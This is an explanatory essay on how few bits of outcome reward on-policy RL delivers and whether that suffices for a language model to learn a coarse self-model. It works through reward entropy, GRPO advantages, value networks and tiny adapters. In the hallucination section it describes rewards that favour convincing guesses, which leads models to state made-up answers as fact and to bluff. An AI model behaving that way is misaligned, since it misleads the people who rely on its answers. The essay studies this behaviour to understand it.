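# How Few Bits a Useful Self-Model Needs When a Language Model Is Rewarded on Its Own Outputs

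## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. In a typical step, the model writes eight separate answers to a maths problem, each with its own working. A program checks the results against the known solution and finds that two are right. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that answers like those two become more likely and answers like the other six less likely.

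The step is meant to improve the model's maths. But all eight marks depend on what this particular model wrote, and another model would have earned different ones. This raises the open question of whether such training can also give a model some working knowledge of itself, such as which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong or when it should check its work. The marks carry very little information, which makes this look unpromising at first, but useful self-knowledge may require very little too.

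### One training step in detail

The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, given a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete output that the model generates during training, and an *outcome reward* is a single score given at the end of it. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the training of an open family of language models. Its maths checker returns 1 if an answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The developers drew eight rollouts for each prompt. For the reasoning models, a rollout averaged more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which together received one score. This setup is still common. For example, the experiments in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also use eight answers per prompt and a reward of 1 or 0.

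The procedure computes each rollout's *advantage*, its reward minus a baseline, to decide how far to raise or lower that rollout's probability. In Olmo 3 the baseline is the group's average reward. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the effect as making the model "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others". If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, so Olmo 3's procedure discards it.

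The *pass rate* is the probability that the model's rollout on a given prompt, or kind of prompt, succeeds. Two successes in eight attempts suggest a pass rate of 25%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. The pass rate depends on the model as well as the prompt, so the same problem can have a pass rate of 25% for one model and 90% for another, and the rate shifts as training changes the weights.

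Training is *on-policy* when the outputs come from the current version of the model. In supervised training, the model instead learns from text that others wrote, and the procedure raises the probability of each next token in that text. A textbook solution, for example, is the same whichever model trains on it, so it doesn't show the mistakes that a particular model would have made. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) conclude that a model has no incentive to model its own behavior during pretraining, the long first phase of supervised learning on general text, because its output never affects its later input. Later training can create that incentive.

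Lambert notes that most such methods run slightly off-policy in practice, because keeping the generating and training copies of a model exactly in sync is slow. In Olmo 3's system, new weights arrive while answers are still being generated, so a rollout can begin under one version of the model and end under the next. The reward then reflects a very recent version of the model rather than the current one, which should matter little for traits that change slowly, such as being weak at geometry.

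### How much a yes-or-no reward can carry

A *bit* is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Less balanced questions yield less on average. If an outcome had probability p, learning that it happened carries −log2 p bits, so a surprising result carries many bits and an expected one carries few. Averaging over success and failure gives the entropy of a pass-or-fail reward:

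h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

Here p is the pass rate. The table works the formula out for four values.

| Pass rate | Bits if the answer is right | Bits if it is wrong | Average, h(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

A reward carries at most one bit on average, when the pass rate is one half. At a pass rate of 0.99, a failure is very informative but happens only once in a hundred attempts, so the average falls to about a twelfth of a bit. The function is symmetric, so a problem the model almost never solves yields as little as one it almost always solves. In the opening example, where the pass rate is 0.25, the eight rewards together carry about 6.5 bits. At Olmo 3's average length, the model would have to generate more than 80,000 tokens of text to get them. In supervised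 training, a single token carries two bits if the model gave it a probability of one quarter.

These figures are upper limits on how much a reward can reveal about the model's ability. If the pass rate is exactly 0.5 and the learner already knows it, the next reward still carries one bit, but that bit reflects only the luck of a single attempt. A reward can narrow down the pass rate only when the pass rate is uncertain, and then by less than the reward's full entropy.

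Some rewards have more than two possible values. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3's developers prompted a second language model to score each answer from 1 to 10. Such a score can carry at most log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is more than the one bit of a yes-or-no reward but still tiny compared with the length of the answer. Text feedback can carry far more. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that many checkable tasks produce error messages or a judge's comments that explain a failure, and it proposes a method that trains on them. Learning about oneself is harder from a single number, and the argument below concerns that case.

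### What counts as a self-model

A *self-model* is anything inside a model that carries information about the model's own behavior and that the model uses to choose what it does. For example, suppose a model often fails at geometry, and some internal quantity is low whenever it works on a geometry problem. If low values make the model recheck its answer, that quantity is a self-model. The definition doesn't require the model to be conscious or able to describe itself.

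It also excludes some things that look like self-knowledge. If a model's training text contains many remarks that language models are bad at geometry, the model might write that it is bad at geometry. The sentence could be true without depending on this model's record. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar concern from Morris and Plunkett, that a report about an internal state can be accurate even though the state did not cause it. The test for a self-model is whether the information changes a decision.

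Experiments by G. and Lindsey show that one of the two conditions can hold without the other. They gave five chat models answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. Every model predicted the next token with more certainty when reading its own text. They trace part of this effect to an internal representation of how unexpected the latest token was; altering that representation changed the certainty of the model's output. The representation therefore carries information about whose text it is and affects what comes next. They also found internal representations of the model's own output uncertainty that an observer could easily read, but altering these barely changed the output. Under the definition above, such a quantity is not a self-model unless the model uses it. The models could also state when someone else had written part of their reply,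 but this ability relied on a separate mechanism, so verbal reports are a poor guide to what a model uses.

Self-models differ in how finely they divide up behavior. Take a model that faces algebra and geometry problems in equal numbers and solves 90% of the algebra and 30% of the geometry. From coarse to fine, it could hold:

- One overall reliability level: 60% of its answers are right. This can justify checking everything or checking nothing, since it draws no line between one problem and another.
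- One level for each kind of task: 90% for algebra, 30% for geometry. Now the model can check only its geometry.
- An estimate for each question. Some geometry problems are easy for it, and it could skip the check on those.
- A prediction of its own exact output, including the particular wrong turn it would take.

*Coarse self-knowledge* means the first two levels. It informs a *gate*, which is a choice, often yes or no, about whether to think longer, check, call a tool such as a calculator, or ask for help.

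Developers already keep records at the first three levels, outside the model. The momentum experiments average the scores of eight answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems into one accuracy figure. Olmo 3's developers found kinds of synthetic maths task on which their model did especially badly, and halved the share of eight of those kinds in the training data. For single questions, they drew eight rollouts per prompt from the starting model and removed the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. Developers use each of these records to make a choice, whereas a self-model would have to do the equivalent work inside the model.

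A finer self-model can be smaller than a coarser one. A rule such as "the longer the problem, the more likely a failure" gives a separate estimate for every question and takes almost no space to store, while a table of a thousand unrelated task types is coarser and much bigger. A coarse self-model also doesn't require any skill at the finest level, where the evidence is in dispute. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior beat other models fine-tuned to predict it. Song and colleagues attribute such results to similarity, because models predict similar models better and each model is most similar to itself. This dispute is about privileged access, which a gate can work without if the estimate is right often enough.

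### The argument in four steps

1. In on-policy training, the rewards concern the model's own behavior.
2. Each reward carries few bits, and a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one.
3. Useful coarse self-knowledge also needs few bits.
4. So sparse rewards could shape coarse self-knowledge, even though they are far too sparse to teach a large body of facts.

The word "could" in the last step is much weaker than "does". If the first three steps hold, they remove the objection that the channel is too narrow, but they do not show that training sends self-knowledge through it.

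Step 1 is true almost by construction, but it leaves open how much of a reward is specific to the model. Part of any task's difficulty is the same for all models (*shared difficulty*), so a model could learn that long proofs often go wrong without learning anything specific to itself. A *model-specific weakness* is a kind of task on which one model does worse than other models' results would suggest. Evidence of self-knowledge would be a trained model whose decisions follow its own weaknesses where these differ from the common pattern. But shared difficulty may be most of what a model needs to know to decide when to check, and a gate that relies on it is still useful.

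The second step needs little proof as an upper bound. It still lacks a measure of how much of the information allowed by that bound reaches the weights, and how small a change in the weights can produce a real change in behavior.

The third requires evidence that a few distinctions improve decisions. A good test compares a gate that uses only the kind of task with one that uses an estimate for each question, giving both the same amount of extra thinking. If the first gate barely improves decisions, its small size doesn't support the argument.

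Step 4 needs the most evidence. The few bits that the rewards provide may improve the model's algebra, tidy its formatting or lengthen its answers, and any of these can raise the reward without a self-model. To show that rewards build a self-model, researchers would need to compare the model before and after training, and do a control run in which the rewards follow another model's successes. They would also need to change the internal quantity and see whether the gate changes with it.

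Finding a clear self-model in a finished system would not show which stage of training produced it. G. and Lindsey measured the self-recognition effect at successive stages of training in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The effect was essentially absent after pretraining. It appeared with supervised fine-tuning, though only for text in the assistant's turn, and spread to other text with preference training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards came last and strengthened it further. Someone who tested only the final model could easily have credited reinforcement learning with an ability that earlier, off-policy training had already produced. Recognizing one's own text is different from knowing how reliable one is, but the same caution applies to both.

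## What a reward on the model's own output tells it

The formula for on-policy updates compares a model's outputs with its other outputs to the same prompt, and only the differences between them have any effect. The first step of the argument, that on-policy rewards concern the model's own behavior, is therefore broader than the formula supports.

### Why only differences count

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces the output y, and R(y) the reward for that output. Training tries to raise the average reward,

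J = Σ π(y) R(y)

where the sum covers every possible output. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the marks, so the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest, is

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

There are far too many possible outputs to add up. The derivation that Lambert gives gets around this with an identity from calculus, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over outputs that the model itself produces:

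∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

A handful of rollouts is enough for a rough estimate of this average. For each rollout, the procedure computes ∇log π(y), the direction in parameter space that makes that output more likely, and multiplies it by the reward. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same reward multiplies every token's gradient.

Now suppose that every output earns the same reward c. The gradient becomes

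∇J = c Σ ∇π(y) = c ∇(Σ π(y)) = c ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the possible outputs always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. A prompt on which every output earns the same reward therefore has no effect on average, whether that reward is 0 or 1. For the same reason, the procedure can subtract a baseline from every reward without changing the expected update, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the output being rewarded. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise. Without one, if all eight sampled answers were right, the update would push the model toward those eight, even though they were sampled by chance.

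With a pass-or-fail reward and the pass rate p as the baseline, the gradient takes a form that is easier to interpret:

∇J = p(1 − p)(D⁺ − D⁻)

D⁺ is the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's right answers, and D⁻ is the same average over its wrong ones. The update is the difference between these two averages, scaled by a factor that depends on the pass rate.

If a model solves every algebra problem and fails every geometry problem, its scores make the weakness obvious, but the expected policy-gradient update is zero on every prompt. The rewards differ only between prompts, and the model doesn't choose its prompts. The policy gradient can use information about a weakness only where some of the model's outputs to the same prompt earn more reward than others.

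The cancellation also depends on the model having written the outputs itself. If another person or model wrote them and each gets a reward of 1, the average of ∇log π(y) is generally not zero, and following it is exactly supervised training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method GRPO, puts supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into one formula, in which supervised fine-tuning gives every example a coefficient of 1. Demonstrations can therefore teach without any contrast between good and bad outputs. Text that the model found unlikely changes the model more, but demonstrations don't include the model's own mistakes.

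Even outputs from an earlier version of the same model seem to be less useful for training than current ones. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One sampled the answers from the starting model throughout, and the other sampled them from the current model. The two did about equally well early on, but sampling from the current model later did clearly better. The paper attributes this to the current model's outputs differing more and more from the starting model's as training goes on. The comparison measured maths accuracy, so it supports learning from current behavior in general but doesn't show whether the same holds for self-knowledge.

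### One problem, two models

Suppose model A solves a problem 90% of the time and model B solves it 10% of the time. In ten attempts each, A gets the typical nine right and B the typical one. After the procedure subtracts the group average, A's right answers have an advantage of +0.1 and its one wrong answer has −0.9. B's one right answer has +0.9 and its wrong answers have −0.1. Both updates have the same scale, since p(1 − p) is 0.09 for each model's success rate p, but A's update mostly moves it away from a rare mistake, while B's mostly moves it toward a rare success.

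Both models still learn to give more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but once they can choose between approaches, training pushes them in opposite directions. Suppose each model answers directly half the time and otherwise writes a short program, which gives the right result half the time for either model. A's average reward is then 0.7. Its direct answers average 0.9, which is 0.2 above its overall average, and its programs average 0.5, which is 0.2 below. B's average reward is 0.3, so its direct answers, at 0.1, are 0.2 below average and its programs, at 0.5, are 0.2 above. Training therefore pushes A toward answering directly and B toward writing programs, even though the problem and the grader are the same.

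A demonstrator who always wrote a program would have pushed both models toward programs. *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, an informal essay by a practitioner, argues that a model should stop imitating as soon as it can make reasonable attempts, because its strengths differ from people's and it can best use them by learning only from its own attempts.

This is the best case for the first step. The difference between the two lessons comes entirely from the difference between the two models.

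### The task's share of the reward

However, the average reward depends on the task as well as the model. B's 10% could come from a weakness specific to B or from a difficulty that other models share. B's training includes no other model's scores to distinguish the two, and B would learn to prefer programs either way.

A single reward can also give information only about the task. If the model answers 42 to a math problem and gets a zero, 42 is wrong no matter who gives it, so a model that becomes less likely to say 42 has learned a little mathematics but nothing about itself.

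*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rewards purely as information about the task. It points out that a model's sampled answers, without their rewards, contain no useful signal for improving at the task, so all the relevant information is in the rewards. This is compatible with the first step, which leaves open how to interpret a reward. A zero is equally consistent with "this line of algebra is invalid", "this problem is hard" and "this model is unreliable at geometry". The update changes whichever weights made the failed outputs more likely than the successful ones, without selecting one of these interpretations.

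Morris and colleagues argue that features of an output that correlate with reward add up over many fresh samples, while unrelated features cancel out. Suppose a model sometimes writes "let me check that" before its final answer. In any one rollout, those words get the same advantage as every other token, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. But if rollouts with a check succeed more often, the words become more likely over many rollouts. Whether they become more likely on every prompt, or only on prompts where the model is unreliable, depends on how the benefit of checking varies across prompts.

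### What group-relative training does with the pass rate

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The Olmo 3 procedure described earlier is a variant that only subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The original version in *DeepSeekMath* also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are.

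With two right answers out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. These figures use the formula in *ClawGym II* (2026), which divides by the full group size when computing the standard deviation. Some programs divide by one less than the group size, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends on this convention, the size of the group, and the diversity of its rewards.

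The table gives the advantages for several possible results.

| Right answers out of 8 | Average subtracted: right / wrong | Also divided by spread: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

When all eight rewards are equal, the second version would divide zero by zero, so programs add a small constant to the spread. Equal rewards are common when a problem is very hard or very easy for the model. At a pass rate of 10%, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power), and at 1%, they all fail 92% of the time. This is why *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* still recommends starting with imitation until the pass rate is above zero.

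Dividing by the spread gives more weight to questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. Lambert describes this as a bias and reports that Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division for that reason. He also gives a reason to keep it, which is that one success among many failures may be the most valuable example in the batch to learn from.

A reader could work out the group's pass rate from any middle row of the table, but the training procedure only uses that rate to scale the update and then discards it. The objective doesn't reward the model for predicting that it would succeed a quarter of the time. The update makes the model slightly more likely to produce answers like the two good ones, which doesn't require a record of how often it used to fail.

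This changes if the sampled outputs differ in how they handle the risk of failure. If some of the eight rollouts hedge, recheck or decline to answer, and earn more on average by doing so, the advantages make that behavior more common. How much a recheck gains depends on how often the first answer is wrong, so the pass rate can influence what the model learns. But the model must already produce such outputs sometimes, and the grader must score them differently. If the grader gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than declining.

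### The value network

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, comes closer to storing the pass rate. It trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the reward the policy will earn. This *value network*, or critic, is typically about as large as the policy. As Lambert describes it, training reduces the squared difference between the network's prediction at each token and the rollout's return. The advantage is the return minus the prediction.

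Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, with no other terms. At the end of the prompt, a perfect value network would output the policy's pass rate on that prompt. At later tokens, it would output the chance of success given the working so far. These outputs estimate the policy's reliability and are learned from its own results. GRPO omits the value network. *DeepSeekMath* explains that the network takes a lot of memory and computation, and that a reward given only at the last token makes it hard to train the network to be accurate at every token.

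Under the definition used here, the value network does not give the policy a self-model, because its estimate affects the policy only through training updates. A developer can therefore deploy the policy alone, or keep the value network to score its answers. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) reports an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model in which the value function from PPO served as a verifier, scoring candidate answers after training. This worked, but less well than the paper's own method, which trains one model both to reason and to verify. A system that combines the policy, its value network and a rule for acting on low scores would have a self-model, even though the policy alone does not.

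Value networks have also been rather inaccurate. *VinePPO* (2024) tested one by restarting the policy 256 times from each step of its reasoning and measuring how often it succeeded. The network's accuracy rose slowly during training to about 65%, and it often gave high values to steps from which the policy almost never succeeded. For most of training, it ranked possible next steps little better than chance. Its errors were larger at later steps, perhaps because early steps look more like the training data and the network can rely on memory there. *TPPO* (2026) similarly found that PPO's critic sometimes predicted that a step would improve the chances of success when it reduced them, and that the critic's accuracy on the direction of these changes fell as training went on.

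These results concern fine distinctions between consecutive steps. A network could make these distinctions badly and still assign lower values to geometry than to algebra. That prediction is much easier, and it is the one that matters for coarse self-knowledge.

### Four ways to absorb a reward

Consider again the model that solves 90% of its algebra problems and 30% of its geometry problems. Training rewards it for right answers, and its score rises. At least four different changes inside the model could be responsible:

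- It gets better at geometry. It makes fewer mistakes, and nothing in it represents how often it makes them.
- It picks up a uniform habit, such as checking every answer. This helps most on geometry, but the model does the same thing on every problem.
- It checks when some internal reliability signal is low, which happens more often on geometry.
- It states a self-description, such as "I often get geometry wrong", and what it writes next follows from that statement.

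Only the last two are self-models, and the self-description counts only if it depends on the model's own record and affects a decision.

It isn't obvious that training will favor a self-model over a habit. Suppose that checking raises the success rate from 90% to 92% on algebra and from 30% to 60% on geometry, and that the two kinds of problem come up equally often. The average reward for three policies is then:

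| Policy | Checking is free | Each check costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Check everything | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Check only geometry | 0.75 | 0.70 |

If checking is free, checking every problem earns the most reward, so training doesn't favor anything more selective. If each check lowers the reward by 0.1, checking only geometry earns 0.04 more per problem than checking everything. In this example, that margin is the only incentive to learn a self-model. It is smaller than the 0.06 gained by checking everything instead of nothing, so a model might well learn to check everything first and become selective later, if at all.

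Such a gate has to capture the benefit of checking, which is not quite the same as the pass rate. If the model nearly always fails a kind of problem and a check never finds the error, checking isn't worthwhile. A gate can also become outdated as the model improves. If training raised the model's direct success on geometry to 90%, and a check added only two points, as it does on algebra, checking geometry would no longer be worthwhile. The rewards would then have to reverse the habit of checking geometry that they had reinforced earlier.

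### The argument from hallucination

The idea that rewards on a model's own answers can reflect something demonstrations miss came up in earlier discussions of hallucination, where a language model states falsehoods as facts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, set it out in a 2023 talk called "RL and Truthfulness". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from that graph.

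Schulman's example was a training question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". This example teaches a model to state the fact if it has already stored it, but to answer anyway if it hasn't. The people who write the training data usually don't know which case applies. Schulman expected the same problem when a larger model writes the data for a smaller one. He proposed using demonstrations to teach a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

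Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, repeats the argument at greater length. The argument applies to questions that the model must answer from stored knowledge rather than from a text in the prompt. Goldberg argues that under reinforcement learning, a model may at first get some credit for lucky guesses, but made-up answers are usually wrong and will score badly in the long run. The model should then learn to rely on what it has stored, or abstain.

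Goldberg also considers teaching a model to refuse by topic, for example to decline all questions about people. He calls this a very weak proxy for declining when it doesn't know the answer. A model taught this rule by a demonstrator will follow it however well it can answer questions about people. But if the model learns the rule from its own low scores on those questions, the rule, though coarse, carries information about that model.

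Later experiments support part of the argument. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by how reliably a model, PaLM 2-S, already answered them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. After long training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 56% of the test questions in the best-known category, compared with 98% after equally long training on best-known facts. Stopping early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts.

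This looks like what Schulman predicted, but a later study casts doubt on the mechanism. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) taught models up to a million invented facts that assigned made-up places to real countries. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have done about the same damage. With a million facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on held-out real facts by 39 percentage points, while the random identifiers reduced it by at most 4 points. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already in the model.

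They also found that a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier outputs cut the loss in their main experiment from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned the new facts almost as well. So supervised training on unknown facts doesn't have to cause this harm. However, both studies measured how often a model gave wrong answers to questions it should have been able to answer. Schulman's main concern was a model that answers when it never had the fact, and testing for that would require counting how often the model bluffs.

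A demonstrator can find out what the model knows by grading the model's own answers, so the claim that a demonstrator can't know this also needs adjusting. Gekhman and colleagues collected 170 answers per question from the model, 10 of them its top choices and 160 sampled at random, and compared them with the correct answer. Removing the facts the model didn't know from the training data removed most of the harm. The part of Schulman's and Goldberg's argument that holds up best is that this evidence has to come from the model's own attempts, whether it reaches the model through rewards or through a person who uses it to choose the training examples.

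Their hopes for reinforcement learning need more qualification. A reader commenting on Goldberg's note pointed to a figure in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, where models trained with human feedback hallucinated more than supervised ones. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. Schulman himself said that human feedback rewards what sounds right, and such a reward can favor a convincing guess. Checking answers against a reference avoids this problem, but *TruthRL* (2025) observes that training on accuracy alone can make a model right much more often and still fail to prevent hallucination, because nothing in the reward is designed to teach it to abstain. Goldberg had anticipated this and suggested a high score for right answers, a lower one for abstaining and a strong penalty for wrong answers. He also warned that if a model never writes "I don't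 know", there are no abstentions for the reward to reinforce.

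## How much information sparse rewards deliver and how small an update can hold it

Eight yes-or-no rewards on one prompt carry at most eight bits, but a training run may use tens of thousands of prompts. Although the total is still tiny compared with the billions of numbers in a language model, it is much larger than the smallest updates that have improved a model's maths.

### From one prompt to a whole run

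With k rollouts on a prompt and a pass rate of p, the rewards carry k·h(p) bits on average, which is at most k. Most of these bits identify which answers were right, but only the number of right answers gives information about the pass rate. Eight rollouts allow nine possible counts, so the count carries at most log2 9, or about 3.2 bits, and much of that is chance variation. If every pass rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, eight rewards reduce the uncertainty about it by about 1.1 bits on average.

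*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, estimates how much information the rewards supplied in one of their training runs. The run used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. At one bit per rollout, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. At a pass rate of 0.9 throughout, they would have supplied about 150,000 bits. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million rollouts, gives at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

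The ceiling applies to what the weights can absorb as well as to the rewards. In the policy-gradient update, the factor ∇log π(y) depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so information about the grader's marks can enter only through the advantage, which is a single number. Later processing cannot add information, so the update carries no more information about the marks than the entropy of that number. Thinking Machines limit this claim to policy gradients. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what it will observe could extract more from each episode.

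Strictly speaking, this bound limits information about the grader, given the current model. It also covers self-knowledge, because a pass rate depends on the model and the grader together. Since the model is already given, any missing information about the pass rate must also come through the rewards.

### Is one bit per rollout too little?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to learn. In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token can provide at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a token still provides about 3 bits late in pretraining. In reinforcement learning with rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per generated token. For long software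 tasks, where he guesses that a rollout runs to a million tokens, it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimates that switching to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

The difference between showing a model the right answer and marking its guess is largest when the model is weak. Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 1 in 100,000. Showing it the answer provides 16.6 bits. Telling it whether its own guess is right provides about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost always wrong and a wrong guess rules out only one option among many. At a probability of one half, both provide one bit. Rewards therefore become informative only after other training has made the model fairly competent.

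Ord warns against reading too much into these ceilings. A learner may use only a small part of the information it receives, and some information is worth far more than the rest. For example, knowing whether an attempt succeeded, which always matters to the task, is far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

The bits in a reward all concern success at the task being trained, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern names, phrasing and facts unrelated to any particular task. A few reward bits can therefore be enough if the pretrained model is already close to doing the task well, though they could never teach it a language from nothing. This is consistent with one set of experiments described below, in which 200 updates were enough for training to converge. Reward bits are noisy, however, because a model can get a right answer by luck.

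Ord suspects that the main drawback of reinforcement learning is a lack of breadth, because it can take a narrow skill very far but supplies too little information to improve the many areas that nobody trains on. Coarse self-knowledge takes few bits, so the shortage of information is not a serious obstacle to it, but the narrowness of the training could be. A model rewarded only for maths receives no evidence about its reliability in law, so any self-knowledge it has there must come from generalization.

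### Room in the adapter

An *adapter* is a small set of trainable numbers added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For each weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to W. The *rank* is the width of the thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, an adapter for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B still has about 3 million trained numbers.

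Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning on maths problems. In a larger run with another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, adapters of different sizes also learned at almost the same rate as full training. Thinking Machines had expected this because earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 3 million parameters could hold about 6 million bits, nearly twenty times what the MATH run could supply. Low-rank adapters fell behind in supervised training on large datasets, which supply far more bits.

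This shows that 3 million numbers are enough, but not how many are needed. Morris and colleagues looked for the lower limit with an adapter called TinyLoRA, which works as follows:

1. Take a frozen weight matrix W and find its strongest directions with a standard factorization, the singular value decomposition. This gives matrices U, Σ and V. The main experiments keep only the two strongest directions.
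2. Before training, generate small random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ and fix them.
3. Train only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ in W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.
4. Let many weight matrices share the same trained numbers.

A single number can adjust the whole model if all the adapted matrices share it, whereas a Llama model with 80 layers and seven adapted matrices in each would need at least 560 numbers without sharing.

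Their best-known result uses 13 trained numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba. The size of this update has several meanings that are easy to confuse:

- *Parameters:* training can change 13 numbers.
- *Dimensions:* the model has 7.6 billion weights, and the update can move them along only 13 directions. This doesn't mean that only 13 weights change. Each number shifts a great many weights together, in a pattern fixed before training.
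- *Stored size:* at 16 bits per number, the update takes 26 bytes.
- *Information:* the update holds at most 208 bits, because 26 bytes can distinguish at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model. If many of those versions behave alike, it effectively holds less.

The 208 bits exclude the information needed to specify the frozen model, the factorization and the random matrices. They also exclude a few choices the researchers based on earlier results, such as keeping two directions.

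The training set, GSM8K, contains 7,500 grade-school maths problems. With four rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, the run produced 90,000 rewards. These rewards carried up to 90,000 bits, but the adapter could store at most 208, less than one bit for every 400 rewards. If a useful self-model takes a few dozen bits, as the next section considers, even this adapter could hold one.

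### How much the 13 numbers improve

With 13 trained parameters, the model scored 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised training. With 120, it scored 95% and 84%. Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They had predicted such a gap, reasoning that supervised training has to store the incidental details of its examples as well as the useful parts.

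However, the comparison changes both the source of the training text and the use of rewards. The supervised model was trained on solutions from the dataset, while the other model was trained on its own answers and their rewards. We can't tell from this result how much of the advantage comes from the reward and how much from the model learning on its own text. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

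The paper also gives two different GSM8K scores for the untrained model. The score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results on harder benchmarks, where 76.0% is the score of the smaller 3-billion-parameter version. Training the 13 numbers adds 15 points if the model started at 76%. If it started at 88.2%, the gain is only about 3 points, and supervised training at that size made the model worse. The higher score comes from another group's evaluation, so both could be correct under different prompts or answer formats. If so, that difference in setup alone changes the score by about 12 points, almost as much as the 15-point gain from training.

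The harder benchmarks show the effect more clearly. For these, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems and tested on six sets, from GSM8K to competition maths. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average score.

| Numbers trained | Size at 16 bits each | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 53.2% | 87% |
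| 392 | 6,272 bits | 54.4% | 95% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million bits | 54.6% | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 122 billion bits | 55.2% | 100% |

An update of 208 bits achieves two thirds of the gain, and enlarging the update from 392 numbers to 100,352 adds almost nothing. The scores for the untrained and the fully trained model again come from the other group, so small differences in the table mean little. Some of the benchmarks are also small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points.

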